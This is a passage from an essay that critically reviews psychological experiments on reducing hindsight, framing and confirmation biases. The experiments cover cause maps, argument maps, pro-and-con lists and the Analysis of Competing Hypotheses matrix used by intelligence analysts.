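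Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that listing ten contrary reasons helped less than listing a few. They studied hindsight bias rather than anchoring, but contrary reasons usually reduce that bias too. Koriat and colleagues mention a 1977 experiment in which hindsight bias shrank greatly after people explained how an event that did not happen might have come about. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, also recommends considering alternative explanations.

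Sanna and colleagues had 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Most of the students learned who had won, and some of these then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. All the students estimated how likely the actual result would have seemed beforehand.

| What the students knew and did | Average probability of the result |
|---|---|
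| Did not know the result | 48% |
| Knew the result, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the result, listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew the result, listed ten alternatives | 68% |

Asking for ten alternatives doubled the hindsight bias, from 10 points to 20. Asking for two reduced it slightly, but the change was not significant. The paper's explanation is that people who struggle to think of alternatives conclude that there can't be many. Students asked for ten came up with 8.8 on average and rated the task as much harder than the other students did. An earlier experiment in the same paper, on 56 students, showed a similar pattern.

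However, there is good reason to doubt these results. Lawrence Sanna left the University of Michigan in 2012, months after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, had presented evidence of ["odd statistical patterns"](Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012)) in his data.

Retraction Watch reported that journals have since retracted eight of his papers, including one on how feelings of ease affect judgments of the past. In the notice for another, he gave the reason that ["the data were invalid"](#).

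The 2002 paper had not been retracted when Uli Schimmack reviewed Sanna's work in *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (Replication Index, 2021). Schimmack found that all nine of Sanna's effects in a meta-analysis of such studies were larger than one standard deviation, far above what other researchers typically get, and that nobody had credibly replicated them. Norbert Schwarz, a co-author, replied that he was not present when the experiments were run but saw no reason why the pattern would not replicate, since it fits many other studies.

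The backfire is therefore unproven but worth guarding against. It would matter most for large maps. A rule of two objections per claim is easy to follow on a map with three claims, but it would require thirty objections on the aluminium tubes map, which has fifteen statements. An analyst who ran out of objections might decide that her argument was sound. Readers of the finished map would not face the same risk, because they would not have struggled to find the objections.

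An analyst can take this precaution with little effort by looking for the two or three strongest objections and getting others from colleagues. The people who filled in Koriat's table had no quota, wrote about three reasons per question and became better calibrated. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a 2003 paper by Sanna and Schwarz, reports that the backfire disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, but its data are open to the same doubts.

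### A workshop for software architects

Most of these experiments prompted people on the spot, but analysts would have to remember the method themselves. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese, 2025) tested whether people use such techniques after a one-hour workshop. The workshop taught them to propose several solutions, name at least one drawback of a solution, and name at least one risk. The main experiment had 16 pairs of students or professionals who had worked on the same software system. One member of each pair attended the workshop while the other took a break. Later, each separately suggested improvements to the system while thinking aloud.

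Coders who did not know who had attended the workshop counted biased statements in the transcripts. Anchoring here meant attachment to a first solution rather than to a number. The coders recorded it when someone favoured a solution without giving facts or considering alternatives, for example by saying that a certain program would be the best choice. The control group made 4.13 such statements per person and the workshop group made 2.75 (p = .04). The workshop group also showed fewer signs of confirmation bias (2.44 against 3.25), but that difference could be due to chance.

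The anchoring score overlaps heavily with what the workshop taught. People who have just learned to mention alternatives and drawbacks will make fewer recommendations that lack them, even if they still prefer their first idea just as strongly. Borowa and colleagues did not measure whether the workshop group chose better solutions. They point out that the control group had no session, so any hour of instruction might have had the same effect. A test of mapping would teach both groups the three techniques and have only one group draw the alternatives and drawbacks as a map.

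## Experiments on mapping a decision before choosing

Psychologists have tested whether drawing a diagram before a decision reduces framing effects, but the diagram was a cause map, which shows what a person thinks causes what. A minister deciding whether to reinforce the border against the neighbour's troops might draw one like this:

- Reinforce the border → the neighbour feels threatened → the neighbour sends more troops
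- Reinforce the border → the army can respond faster to an attack
- Wait → the neighbour's exercise ends → tension falls

Each arrow in a cause map means that one thing leads to another, whereas a line in an argument map means that one statement is a reason to believe or doubt another. A cause map has no contention at the top, so a single map can cover every option.

### Mapping before or after the choice

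Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues (1999), in *Breaking the frame*, gave final-year management students a detailed business scenario that called for a strategic decision, worded positively for some and negatively for others. With each wording, some students drew a cause map before deciding and others drew it afterwards. Only the students who decided first showed the framing effect. A second study found the same with senior managers, whose scenario closely resembled a dilemma their own organisation faced at the time.

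Like the car experts who priced the Opel, these managers knew their subject, which makes the result more relevant to analysts than most experiments on students. But the managers who mapped first had also spent longer on the problem and thought harder about it before choosing. The experiment therefore compares mapping with deciding soon after reading, and it had no group that spent the same time thinking without a map.

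### Wright and Goodwin's challenge

Wright and Goodwin (2002) tested a simpler alternative to cause mapping in *Eliminating a framing bias by using simple instructions to 'think harder'*. Instructing undergraduates to think harder removed the framing effect without a map. The study found no framing effect among people with managerial experience, so a map would have had no framing bias to correct. Wright and Goodwin also observed that experienced people try to avoid risk and invent new strategies, which the original task gave them little opportunity to do. For example, a real manager who dislikes both options might propose a small trial of one of them.

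Hodgkinson, Maule and colleagues (2002) replied in *Further reflections on the elimination of framing bias in strategic decision making*, using Wright and Goodwin's data. They argued that their scenarios had been realistic enough, and that Wright and Goodwin's alternative was a decision tree, a diagram in which each option branches into its possible outcomes. In their view, the tree was no simpler than a cause map, did not remove the framing effect and confused people.

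So one team concluded from these data that the alternative removed the bias, and the other that it did not. Researchers can disagree like this because they use different standards for when a framing effect has gone. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, give an example from a 1993 study by Kazuhisa Takemura. Among people who had to justify their choice, 54 percent preferred the risky option under the gain wording and 81 percent under the loss wording. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect, because a majority preferred the risky option both times. LeBoeuf and Shafir do, since the change of wording shifted preferences by 27 percentage points. Theirs is the better standard, because an analyst's customers care how far the wording moves decisions, whether or not the majority changes.

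The claim that experience protects people from framing effects seems to conflict with other research. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite eight studies in which wording swayed experts as much as novices. One is a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, which Woodhead (2006) describes in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*. Physicians, patients and graduate students chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried a greater risk of early death but better odds of living for years. Radiation was the choice of 25 percent when the figures showed how many patients survived and 42 percent when they showed how many died. Wright and Goodwin's experienced participants may have resisted the wording of one business scenario without being immune to framing in general, and framing did sway Hodgkinson and colleagues' senior managers.

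Wright and Goodwin have a stronger case about the method. Neither side showed that a cause map works better than the same amount of careful thought, so careful thought alone might have been enough. It is up to people who recommend maps to show that maps do better.

### Whether more thought is enough

Hodgkinson and colleagues had expected mapping to work because they accepted the growing view that effortful thought weakens the framing effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir doubted this and tested it on 365 Princeton undergraduates with seven well-known framing problems. They asked half of the students to explain each choice briefly, and gave all of them a questionnaire on how much they enjoy effortful thinking.

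All seven problems produced a framing effect. In the disease problem, for example, 28 percent chose the gamble when the outcomes were given as lives saved and 68 percent when they were given as deaths. Neither writing a rationale nor enjoying thinking made a reliable difference. Only one of the 28 statistical tests for such a difference was significant, and it went in the wrong direction. On a version of the lung cancer problem, the students who explained their choices showed a framing effect and the others did not.

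The finding undermines Hodgkinson and colleagues' explanation of why their maps worked, but it also weakens the opposing view that any extra thought would have worked as well. It is not decisive, because the prompt asked students for their preference and their reasons in the same sentence. Many probably chose first and then justified their choice, as the students who mapped after choosing did.

In a 1997 experiment by Winston Sieck and Frank Yates, one group had to write why their choice was "the smart thing to do" before making it. A second group knew they would have to write about their choice afterwards, and a third wrote nothing. On the disease problem, the framing effect appeared in the second and third groups but not in the first, which suggests that writing helps only if it comes before the choice. On a scholarship problem, however, writing first did not remove the effect.

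The people who wrote first had to spend 50 minutes on the problem before choosing, yet the certain option was still 18 percentage points more popular under one wording than under the other. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that the long wait may have distracted people from the original wording. If so, an analyst could get some of the same benefit by working on something else for an hour.

Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley's 1991 study has a similar weakness. They reported a framing effect only among people who did not write a rationale. But LeBoeuf and Shafir note that only two of its problems showed the effect among those people, and that several others showed none in either group, so there were few framing effects for a rationale to remove. One problem showed the effect only among people who wrote a rationale.

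### Listing advantages and disadvantages

An argument map has places for objections as well as for reasons supporting a choice, so the framing experiments closest to mapping are those in which people list the arguments for and against each option. In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (2008), Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues gave 102 undergraduates three versions of the lung cancer decision. Some listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the three versions, and the group that made lists showed it in neither of those.

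Woodhead used the same kind of list with 63 students and 61 people aged 65 or over. Her control group had a well-matched task, which took time and effort but gave them no reason to think about cancer. They read short passages on stress, dental care and fitness, and wrote what they would change in their own lives. All participants saw three formats in the same order, worded either entirely in terms of survival or entirely in terms of death. One gave running totals of survivors or deaths, another gave the number in each period, and the last gave average life expectancy. The figures below show how many percentage points more popular surgery was under the survival wording.

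| Age group | Format | Control group | After listing pros and cons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Running totals | 38 | 22 |
| Students | Number in each period | 38 | 17 |
| Students | Life expectancy | 6 | 18 |
| 65 and over | Running totals | −1 | 45 |
| 65 and over | Number in each period | 43 | 40 |
| 65 and over | Life expectancy | 23 | 17 |

Woodhead concludes that the lists protected the students, because the wording no longer had a significant effect on their choices. But gaps of 22 and 17 points between the wordings remained, and they missed significance partly because only 15 or 16 students saw each wording. The lists helped only if the gap was smaller with them than without them, and the reductions of 16 and 21 points could easily be chance in groups this small.

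If anything, the older participants did worse after listing. The life expectancy figures were the same under both wordings, so only the other two formats could test for a framing effect. Averaged over those two, listing cut the gap between wordings from 38 points to 19 among the students, but the gap rose from 21 to 42 among the older people. Woodhead found this hard to explain, but her impression was that many older participants ignored the figures and wrote down what they had heard from friends and relatives. An experienced analyst could make the same mistake by filling in the map with memories of earlier crises when the answer depends on the current reports.

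With so few people, the rise could also be due to chance. An experiment would need nearly 200 people for each combination of wording and technique, or close to 800 in all, to detect reliably that a technique halves a 40-point gap. Almashat and colleagues had 102 in total. Listing pros and cons may well reduce framing effects in students, but there is little evidence that it does, and none that it helps older people.

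### How the wording affects the reasons

A list of arguments can fail because the wording of the problem has already influenced what goes on it. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) tested this with online workers in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*. The researchers used a version of the disease problem in which 720 people would otherwise die, to make the proportions harder to work out. Participants typed their thoughts about the two programmes one at a time, chose a programme, and then labelled each thought as an advantage or disadvantage of one of the programmes.

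Among the 170 people in the first study, those who read about lives saved listed on average 1.18 more thoughts favouring the certain programme than favouring the gamble. For those who read about deaths, the difference was 0.41. The first group also tended to list thoughts favouring the certain programme earlier, though this result was borderline (p = .052). The certain programme was chosen by 71 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second, so listing thoughts before choosing did not remove the framing effect. Listing may have reduced the effect, but the study could not test this because no group chose without listing.

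Wall and colleagues think that when the wording makes one option attractive, people look for reasons for it first, and those reasons crowd out reasons for the other. This resembles one explanation of anchoring, in which a suggested price brings to mind facts that fit it. But the correlation could also mean that people decided at once and then wrote down reasons for their decision. So in another study, they told 534 people which programme to give reasons for first.

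When people began with the option that their wording made attractive, the odds of choosing the certain programme were about 5.8 times as high under the gain wording as under the loss wording. When they began with the other option, the odds were about twice as high. A repeat with 576 people, which used Ebola as the disease, children as the victims and photographs alongside the text, found similar ratios (5.2 and 1.8). Reversing the order in which people look for reasons therefore weakens the framing effect but does not remove it.

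For people who map arguments, this is the most useful experiment on framing, because the instruction would be easy to add to any mapping course. But an analyst has to know which option the wording favours before she can start with the other one. Two colleagues could avoid this problem by starting from different options and comparing their maps. An analyst working alone might still notice that her first reasons were all on the same side.

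The wording of a case may affect cause maps too. Crawford's (2021) doctoral thesis, *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, which Wright supervised, studied exercises in which people imagine how the future might develop. Participants read business cases that described a high or a low threat. Her results suggest that even a very small change in the information can bias how people generate ideas, link causes and evaluate the results. Someone who has read the high-threat case may therefore draw an alarming map. This makes it more surprising that mapping removed the framing effect in Hodgkinson and colleagues' experiment, and is another reason to repeat that experiment.

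### From cause maps to argument maps

Cause maps might work by connecting an option's gains to its losses, with effort playing little part. In the disease problem, the words "200 people will be saved" leave readers to work out that 400 will die. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) added a causal explanation connecting the gains to the losses, and the framing effect disappeared. For example, the text might say that there is only enough medicine for 200 of the 600 patients, and readers can then hardly think of the survivors without thinking of the others. People who draw a cause map may make this connection themselves by following each option through to all its effects.

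An argument map leads to this less naturally. If the contention mentions only the 200 saved, the analyst may leave out the 400 deaths or list them as an objection. Because the deaths restate the main reason, listing them as an objection would count one fact on both sides. The thoughts that Wall and colleagues collected suggest that people also write more reasons for whichever option the wording favours. In Uncharted's colours, the extra reasons would appear as green boxes, and a reviewer could not tell that the wording had put them there.

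A cause map also treats the options equally, because the person can trace each one from its own starting point. The nearest equivalent among argument maps is a separate map for each option, drawn before the choice. Fiol and Huff argue in *Maps for Managers* that managers need a portfolio of different kinds of maps, and that how the maps interact matters as much as what each one does. An analyst could use a cause map to work out what each option would lead to and an argument map to check whether there is good evidence for each arrow. A cause map has no place for that evidence, so it can look just as convincing when the arrows are guesses.

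Another remedy is to map both wordings, but the timing matters. In their second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, and 72 percent made the same choice both times. People who enjoy effortful thinking were more consistent than others (79 percent against 65), but the wording had influenced their first answers just as much. They seem to have recognised the problem and stuck to an answer influenced by the first wording. An analyst who maps the second wording after making up her mind could do the same and take her consistency as a sign that she was right.

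Reading two versions of a choice before deciding may work better than drawing a map of it. Woodhead describes a 1999 experiment by Lisa Bernstein, Gretchen Chapman and Arthur Elstein, in which people imagined having a chronic illness and chose a second drug to take with their first. One version gave the effects of the second drug separately, and the other combined the effects of both drugs into a single life expectancy. The wording had less influence on people who read both versions before choosing.

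How people draw the map could also matter. Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, compared drawing a cause map freehand with taking the factors in pairs and asking whether one affects the other, which means 45 pairs for ten factors. The pairwise method produced more elaborate maps, but people found it harder, less engaging and less representative of their thinking. The comparison did not cover framing, so it does not show whether the extra detail would protect people better against framing effects or just tire them. The same question applies to argument mapping when people must identify an unstated assumption at every line.

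The managers in the 1999 study also differed from most analysts in that they chose a course of action, whereas an analyst usually judges what is happening and leaves the choice to somebody else. The analyst's wording then frames the choice for that person. A minister who reads that a garrison has an 80 percent chance of holding may act differently from one who reads that it has a 20 percent chance of falling. If mapping before choosing does protect people from framing, the minister would have to draw the map, and few ministers have the time. The analyst can help more easily by giving both figures.

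## Experiments with evidence matrices

The framing experiments asked people to choose a course of action. Analysts more often have to decide which explanation of the evidence is right, and Heuer designed his matrix, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), for that task. Several experiments on ACH have recruited people who have worked in intelligence, so they test more directly than the studies of displays or lists whether setting out the evidence makes analysts less biased.

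### What a matrix leaves out

Like an argument map, an ACH matrix keeps the evidence in view, has a place for evidence against the analyst's favoured hypothesis, and leaves the analyst to decide how much each item counts. Van Gelder (2009) compared ACH with hypothesis mapping, a relative of argument mapping that he recommended to analysts. He thought that both methods add rigour by making people fit their thinking to an explicit structure, and that each has strengths the other lacks.

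The matrix is better than an argument map for comparing hypotheses. In the example of the troops at the border, it shows that the army's habit of exercising every autumn fits an attack as well as an exercise. An argument map has only one contention, so the same fact looks like a good reason to expect an exercise.

The map shows why an item counts better than the matrix does. Once the analyst accepts that this army sets up field hospitals in every large exercise, she changes the minus in her matrix to a plus. The map has a box for that reason, but a colleague who doubts the plus can't find it in the matrix. An encyclopedia article, also called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, lists this among van Gelder's criticisms of ACH. He also objects that no item is consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis on its own. The hospitals count against an exercise only if armies in training do without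 them, and a matrix has no place for that assumption.

ACH could therefore reduce bias by relieving working memory or delaying the verdict, as argument maps might, but not by exposing hidden assumptions. Even if ACH fails to reduce bias, maps could still do so by exposing those assumptions.

### The explosion on the USS Iowa

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, ran an early experiment that compared ACH with less formal methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that he found significant advantages for ACH. According to Cheikes and colleagues, though, ACH helped his analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another.

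Folker's problems had fewer than 20 items of evidence each, so Cheikes and colleagues used 60. Their 24 volunteers worked for a large research and development company, and 12 had experience as intelligence analysts. The volunteers had to judge what caused the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the USS Iowa, a question nobody has settled. The three hypotheses were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction had caused a spark, and that the gun captain had hidden an incendiary device among the bags. After every 15 items, the volunteers divided 100 points among the hypotheses. Half of them used ACH, rating each item against each hypothesis from −2 to +2 as they read. The others rated the items only at the end.

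The researchers had arranged the evidence so that a group free of anchoring would move its points towards friction by the end.

| Average points | After 15 items | After 60 items |
|---|---|---|
| Friction, with ACH | 22.9 | 31.6 |
| Friction, without ACH | 30.2 | 28.5 |
| Ramming, with ACH | 42.6 | 36.4 |
| Ramming, without ACH | 38.3 | 42.8 |

Only the ACH group moved towards friction, but with 12 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Ramming still had the most points in both groups. People gave about as many points to the hypothesis they had favoured at first with ACH (47) as without it (51).

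This is weak evidence both of anchoring and about ACH. By the researchers' own ratings, friction ended with slightly less supporting evidence than either rival hypothesis and led only because less evidence contradicted it. The ACH group finished with 36 points for ramming and 32 for each of the others, which is a defensible reading of such a close case.

The results on confirmation bias are more informative, because the ratings distinguish misinterpreting evidence from giving it too little weight. Of participants' 984 ratings of items that the researchers thought relevant to a hypothesis, only 14 pointed the opposite way from the researchers' own. More often, participants rated an irrelevant item as supporting or opposing a hypothesis, but they did not do so significantly more in favour of the hypothesis they preferred.

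Participants showed bias in how they weighted the evidence. Cheikes and colleagues correlated each person's confidence in a hypothesis with the ratings that person gave the next fifteen items for it. The correlation was .31 overall, when it should have been about zero if earlier beliefs had no influence. Some of this influence might be reasonable, since someone who knows gun machinery may have good grounds for finding every report about ramming persuasive. The correlation was .28 with ACH and .36 without it, not a significant difference.

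A difference appeared only when the researchers separated people with experience of intelligence analysis from people without it.

| Correlation between confidence and later ratings | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced in intelligence analysis | .303 (5 people) | .176 (7 people) |
| No such experience | .193 (7 people) | .774 (5 people) |

Among people without experience, ACH seems to have removed most of a very strong bias. The reported significance (p < .001) is misleading, though, because the test treated each person's nine observations as if they came from nine people. The figure of .774 comes from five volunteers. Cheikes and colleagues had not recruited people by experience, so the comparison was unplanned, and the ACH group had also taken a tutorial that stressed contrary evidence.

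Taken at face value, the result suggests that ACH helps novices but not the analysts it is meant for. ACH may instead help only where there is a large bias to remove, and the experienced volunteers may have had little, but twelve people are too few to tell.

### Fifty analysts and a captured stranger

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a larger experiment on how 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation reasoned. The analysts had worked in the job for 14 months on average. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day's training in ACH and were told to use it. The others could use any method they liked and had the training afterwards.

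The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the region's population each tribe made up. For 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, they also knew how common each was in every tribe and whether the man had it. This was enough to calculate the correct answer with Bayes' rule, assuming that the characteristics are independent of one another within each tribe. The man had a 46 percent chance of being from the Conda, who made up 30 percent of the population, and a 31 percent chance of being from the Dengo, who made up 45 percent.

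| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which items best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether other assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
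| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) made the analysts more thorough in most of the ways the method requires, but no more accurate. Neither group did much better than guessing, which would have been right a quarter of the time.

The row on population shares is the most relevant to neglect of probability. ACH has no step for base rates, and analysts who used it were much less likely to take them into account, even though they had the figures. A technique may lead people to overlook information it gives them no place to record. Argument maps have no place for base rates either, so a mapping course would do well to require students to include them.

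The untrained analysts showed little confirmation bias for ACH to reduce. Among the 20 whose method was clear enough to classify, only four relied on supporting evidence alone. Fourteen of the untrained analysts drew a matrix with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows without being asked. Because the untrained analysts were often doing part of ACH already, the experiment was a demanding test of the training, but it did not compare using a matrix with using none.

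The trained group also did not follow ACH exactly. Analysts using ACH are supposed to compare hypotheses by the evidence against them, but only 5 of the 25 did so, and 19 counted evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues mention an earlier study in which US Army intelligence officers also resisted using ACH after training and repeated instructions. These experiments show the effects of an organisation teaching ACH, which may differ from the effects of applying it as Heuer intended.

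After the exercise, the analysts gave each tribe a percentage probability. The four figures should have totalled 100, but they averaged 177 with ACH and 154 without it. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) describe the ACH group as less coherent and marginally less accurate. Both differences could be due to chance (p = .13 and .14), so a fairer summary is that ACH did not help and may have done some harm.

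ACH did make analysts much better at rating which characteristics were useful for telling the tribes apart. Their ratings had an average correlation of .68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, against .17 for the untrained group. But ACH users who rated the evidence well were no more accurate than those who rated it badly. One explanation is that a matrix helps people notice which evidence matters, and they then lose this benefit when they reduce the evidence to pluses and minuses and add them up.

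Simple arithmetic helped more. Adjusting each analyst's four percentages so that they added up to 100 cut the average error by about a third.

### Law students, groups and graffiti

The analysts received all the evidence in the tribes problem, so it could not show whether ACH makes the search for evidence less one-sided. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a case in which a suspect seemed guilty and let them choose further questions to ask. One group learned ACH, and the other received information about cognitive biases.

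The researchers had expected ACH to reduce bias, but neither group showed any. Both chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, and both thought him less likely to be guilty after seeing the answers. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix, and they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100 on average. The study is therefore weak evidence against ACH. The control group may have searched fairly because it had just read about bias. If so, a short warning worked as well as training in ACH, at least for law students who had no stake in the case.

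Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the British government teaches its analysts, using a case based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial-position effects, in which people give extra weight to information that comes first or last. Giving extra weight to early information is one way of anchoring on a first hypothesis. According to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothes.is (2024), Whitesmith's participants were seven intelligence staff and 39 staff and students of King's College London. An experiment of that size has less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit. Whether participants suspected deception had the strongest influence on how credible they found a report. Tolcott's Army analysts had also explained away contrary reports as deception, and the matrix does not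 prevent analysts from doing this.

Heuer also recommended ACH for teams, because a matrix can show colleagues where they disagree. The CACHE study, by Gregorio Convertino and others in 2008, gave a shared version of the matrix to nine groups of three students who worked in different places. The evidence favoured one hypothesis at first and then balanced out. Dhami and colleagues report that confirmation bias persisted in all kinds of groups but was stronger when the members had started with similar beliefs. Every group used ACH, so the study can't show whether the matrix helped. It does suggest that the members' initial beliefs matter, which fits the view that much of the protection against bias comes from colleagues who disagree.

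The tribes problem was also unrealistically tidy, as Karvetski and Mandel acknowledge. In their own experiment, 227 Canadian graduates judged six graffiti cases in which the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence used the same words and codes that analysts use. A background check might say that the suspect was "likely" to be a gang member, and each informant had a reliability grade. Beforehand, participants said what percentage each term meant to them. No case had a correct answer, but the researchers could use Bayes' rule to work out what each participant should conclude from their own reading of the evidence.

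ACH gave no advantage on any of several tests of consistency. With or without it, people gave the two explanations probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent, and they judged equivalent cases differently. Both groups also changed their minds too little in response to the evidence, a bias called conservatism. Nobody has run the same test with argument maps.

The ACH users also gave weight to evidence that should have had none. If an informant who calls the suspect a gang member has a 50 percent chance of being right, the report fits both explanations equally well. But people tended to rate such reports as fitting the explanation the informant had named. Karvetski and Mandel had predicted this from research on framing, which finds that people are influenced more by what a statement mentions than by what it implies. Someone drawing an argument map could make the same mistake by entering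 such a report as a reason.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment, with Daniel Irwin, in which people judged a problem both before and after using ACH. After using it, their probabilities were less coherent and their group averages less accurate. People also tended to count two items that always went together as separate pieces of evidence, and making the overlap more obvious made this worse.

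### Hypotheses in rows or in columns

The trials of ACH combine training, instructions and a table, so they can't show which part caused a result. In 2024 Dhami and colleagues tested the table alone. They gave people two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already rated as consistent, highly consistent, inconsistent or highly inconsistent with each hypothesis. The items had no content beyond labels such as "evidence from source 1". The following totals for two of the problems count one point for an ordinary rating and two for a strong one.

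| Points | Problem 1: A | Problem 1: B | Problem 2: A | Problem 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence | 9 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Contrary evidence | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Supporting minus contrary | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The choices show how people combine evidence. Somebody who counts only supporting evidence will choose A in the first problem and B in the second. Somebody who counts only contrary evidence, as ACH recommends, will choose B in the first and A in the second. Somebody who weighs both kinds will choose B in both.

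In the first study, 161 staff and students at a British university did Problem 1 without any training in ACH. Some saw the hypotheses in columns, as in ACH, some saw them in rows, and some read a paragraph on each hypothesis.

| Layout | Chose A, which suggests relying on supporting evidence alone |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses in columns (ACH) | 61.8% (34 of 55) |
| Hypotheses in rows | 39.2% (20 of 51) |
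| Paragraphs | 67.3% (37 of 55) |

The layout made a significant difference overall (p = .009), and only the group that saw the hypotheses in rows mostly chose B. The ACH layout was hardly better than paragraphs. No layout made people more responsive to information about source credibility. About three-quarters of those who could be tested changed their answer when credibility ratings reversed the balance of evidence, whichever layout they saw.

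Dhami and colleagues suggest that rows are easier because people read from side to side and can take in one hypothesis at a time, with less to remember. But the paragraphs also dealt with one hypothesis at a time and produced the most one-sided choices, which counts against part of this explanation. Perhaps people need both the grid and the horizontal arrangement.

The finding should be replicated before anyone redesigns ACH around it. A direct comparison of rows with columns gives a p of about .02, or about .06 after correcting for the three possible comparisons. The ratings in the paper's appendix for the row layout differ slightly from the others, giving B 7 points of support instead of 6. If participants saw those ratings, A's lead was smaller for those who counted only support, which might explain a little of the difference. A single choice between A and B is also a crude measure, although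 it agreed fairly well with participants' descriptions of how they had decided.

The experiment is at best weak evidence about argument maps. A map, like the row layout, keeps everything about one hypothesis together, but so does a paragraph. Both matrices, like a map, let the reader see at once which items are contrary, but this did not prevent one-sided choices when the hypotheses were in columns.

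### Do analysts rely on supporting evidence?

The second study tested whether analysts make the mistake that ACH is meant to correct. Dhami and colleagues gave both problems, with the hypotheses in columns, to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets on the first day of a training course. The choices of 66.1 percent suggested that they weighed both supporting and contrary evidence, while 19.4 percent seemed to count only supporting evidence and 14.5 percent only contrary evidence.

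These figures account for everybody, so nobody chose A in both problems. None of the three methods would produce that pair of answers, but about a quarter of people would have given it by guessing. The analysts must therefore have been working the answers out, which makes the classification more believable than would be expected from only two questions.

In Problem 1, with the same layout, 62 percent of the university group in the first study chose A, against 19 percent of the Dutch analysts. The groups differed in much besides their work. The university participants were 20 years old on average and 90 percent were women, whereas most of the analysts were men in their twenties or thirties. The analysts also did far better on a short test of whether people question their first answer. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that analysts have a bias just because students do. We also can't assume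 that putting the hypotheses in rows would help analysts, since the study did not vary the layout for them.

Analysts' use of credibility ratings was related to how they combined evidence. When the ratings showed that most of the evidence for one hypothesis came from poor sources, 98 percent of those who weighed both sides changed their answer. In the small group who counted only contrary evidence, three of nine did.

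These results don't show that analysts are free of confirmation bias, because the participants had no earlier opinion to protect and somebody else had already rated the evidence. In the USS Iowa experiment, the bias arose when people rated the evidence themselves after forming a view. An analyst could rate every report she disliked a little too low, add up both columns of her matrix correctly, and still get a biased answer. The same could happen with an argument map.

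### The case against counting only contrary evidence

In Problem 2, ACH's rule leads to hypothesis A because it has fewer points against it, although B has a much better balance of points for and against. Dhami and colleagues report the criticism that this replaces confirmation bias with a "disconfirmation" bias. An analyst who concentrates on disproving hypotheses may end up with a false one that little evidence happens to contradict. Vague or uninvestigated hypotheses have an advantage under such a rule.

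Heuer's rule draws on Karl Popper's view that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But analysts usually ask about particular events, such as whether the troops at the border will attack, and a single report rarely rules out such a hypothesis because contrary evidence, like supporting evidence, is uncertain.

Ignoring support can also discard useful information. Suppose an army planning an attack cancels all leave 90 percent of the time, and an army holding an exercise does so 30 percent of the time. News of cancelled leave then triples the odds of an attack. An analyst might reasonably mark it as consistent with both hypotheses, or as highly consistent with an attack and consistent with an exercise. Either way the row has no minus, so the report doesn't change the score. Four independent reports of this strength would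 turn even odds into 81 to 1, but ACH would still show a tie.

The rule's result also depends on where people draw the line between "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent", which ACH does not define. Suppose five reports count mildly against one hypothesis, at −1 each, and three count more strongly against another. If the analyst scores the three as −1 each, the second hypothesis ranks higher, with a total of −3 against −5. If she scores them as −2 each, its total is −6 and it ranks lower.

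The best defence of the rule is that the ratings should be comparative. If the analyst marks cancelled leave as inconsistent with an exercise because it is much less likely in an exercise than before an attack, the minus records the information and the rule works reasonably well. A reader who annotated a review of ACH on Hypothes.is suggests that people may do this by instinct, even without a definition. The same reader thinks the rule may guard against the common error of collecting evidence for one's own theory without noticing that it fits other theories about as well, but concedes that this tendency has not shown up in the experiments. ACH already tells the analyst to set aside items that fit every hypothesis equally, so the rule adds protection only if she fails to spot them.

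In practice most people don't follow the rule, which limits the harm. Only a fifth of the British analysts trained in ACH followed it. Analysts who use the standard ACH software have less choice, because the program calculates a score from the inconsistent ratings.

### How far the trials count against ACH

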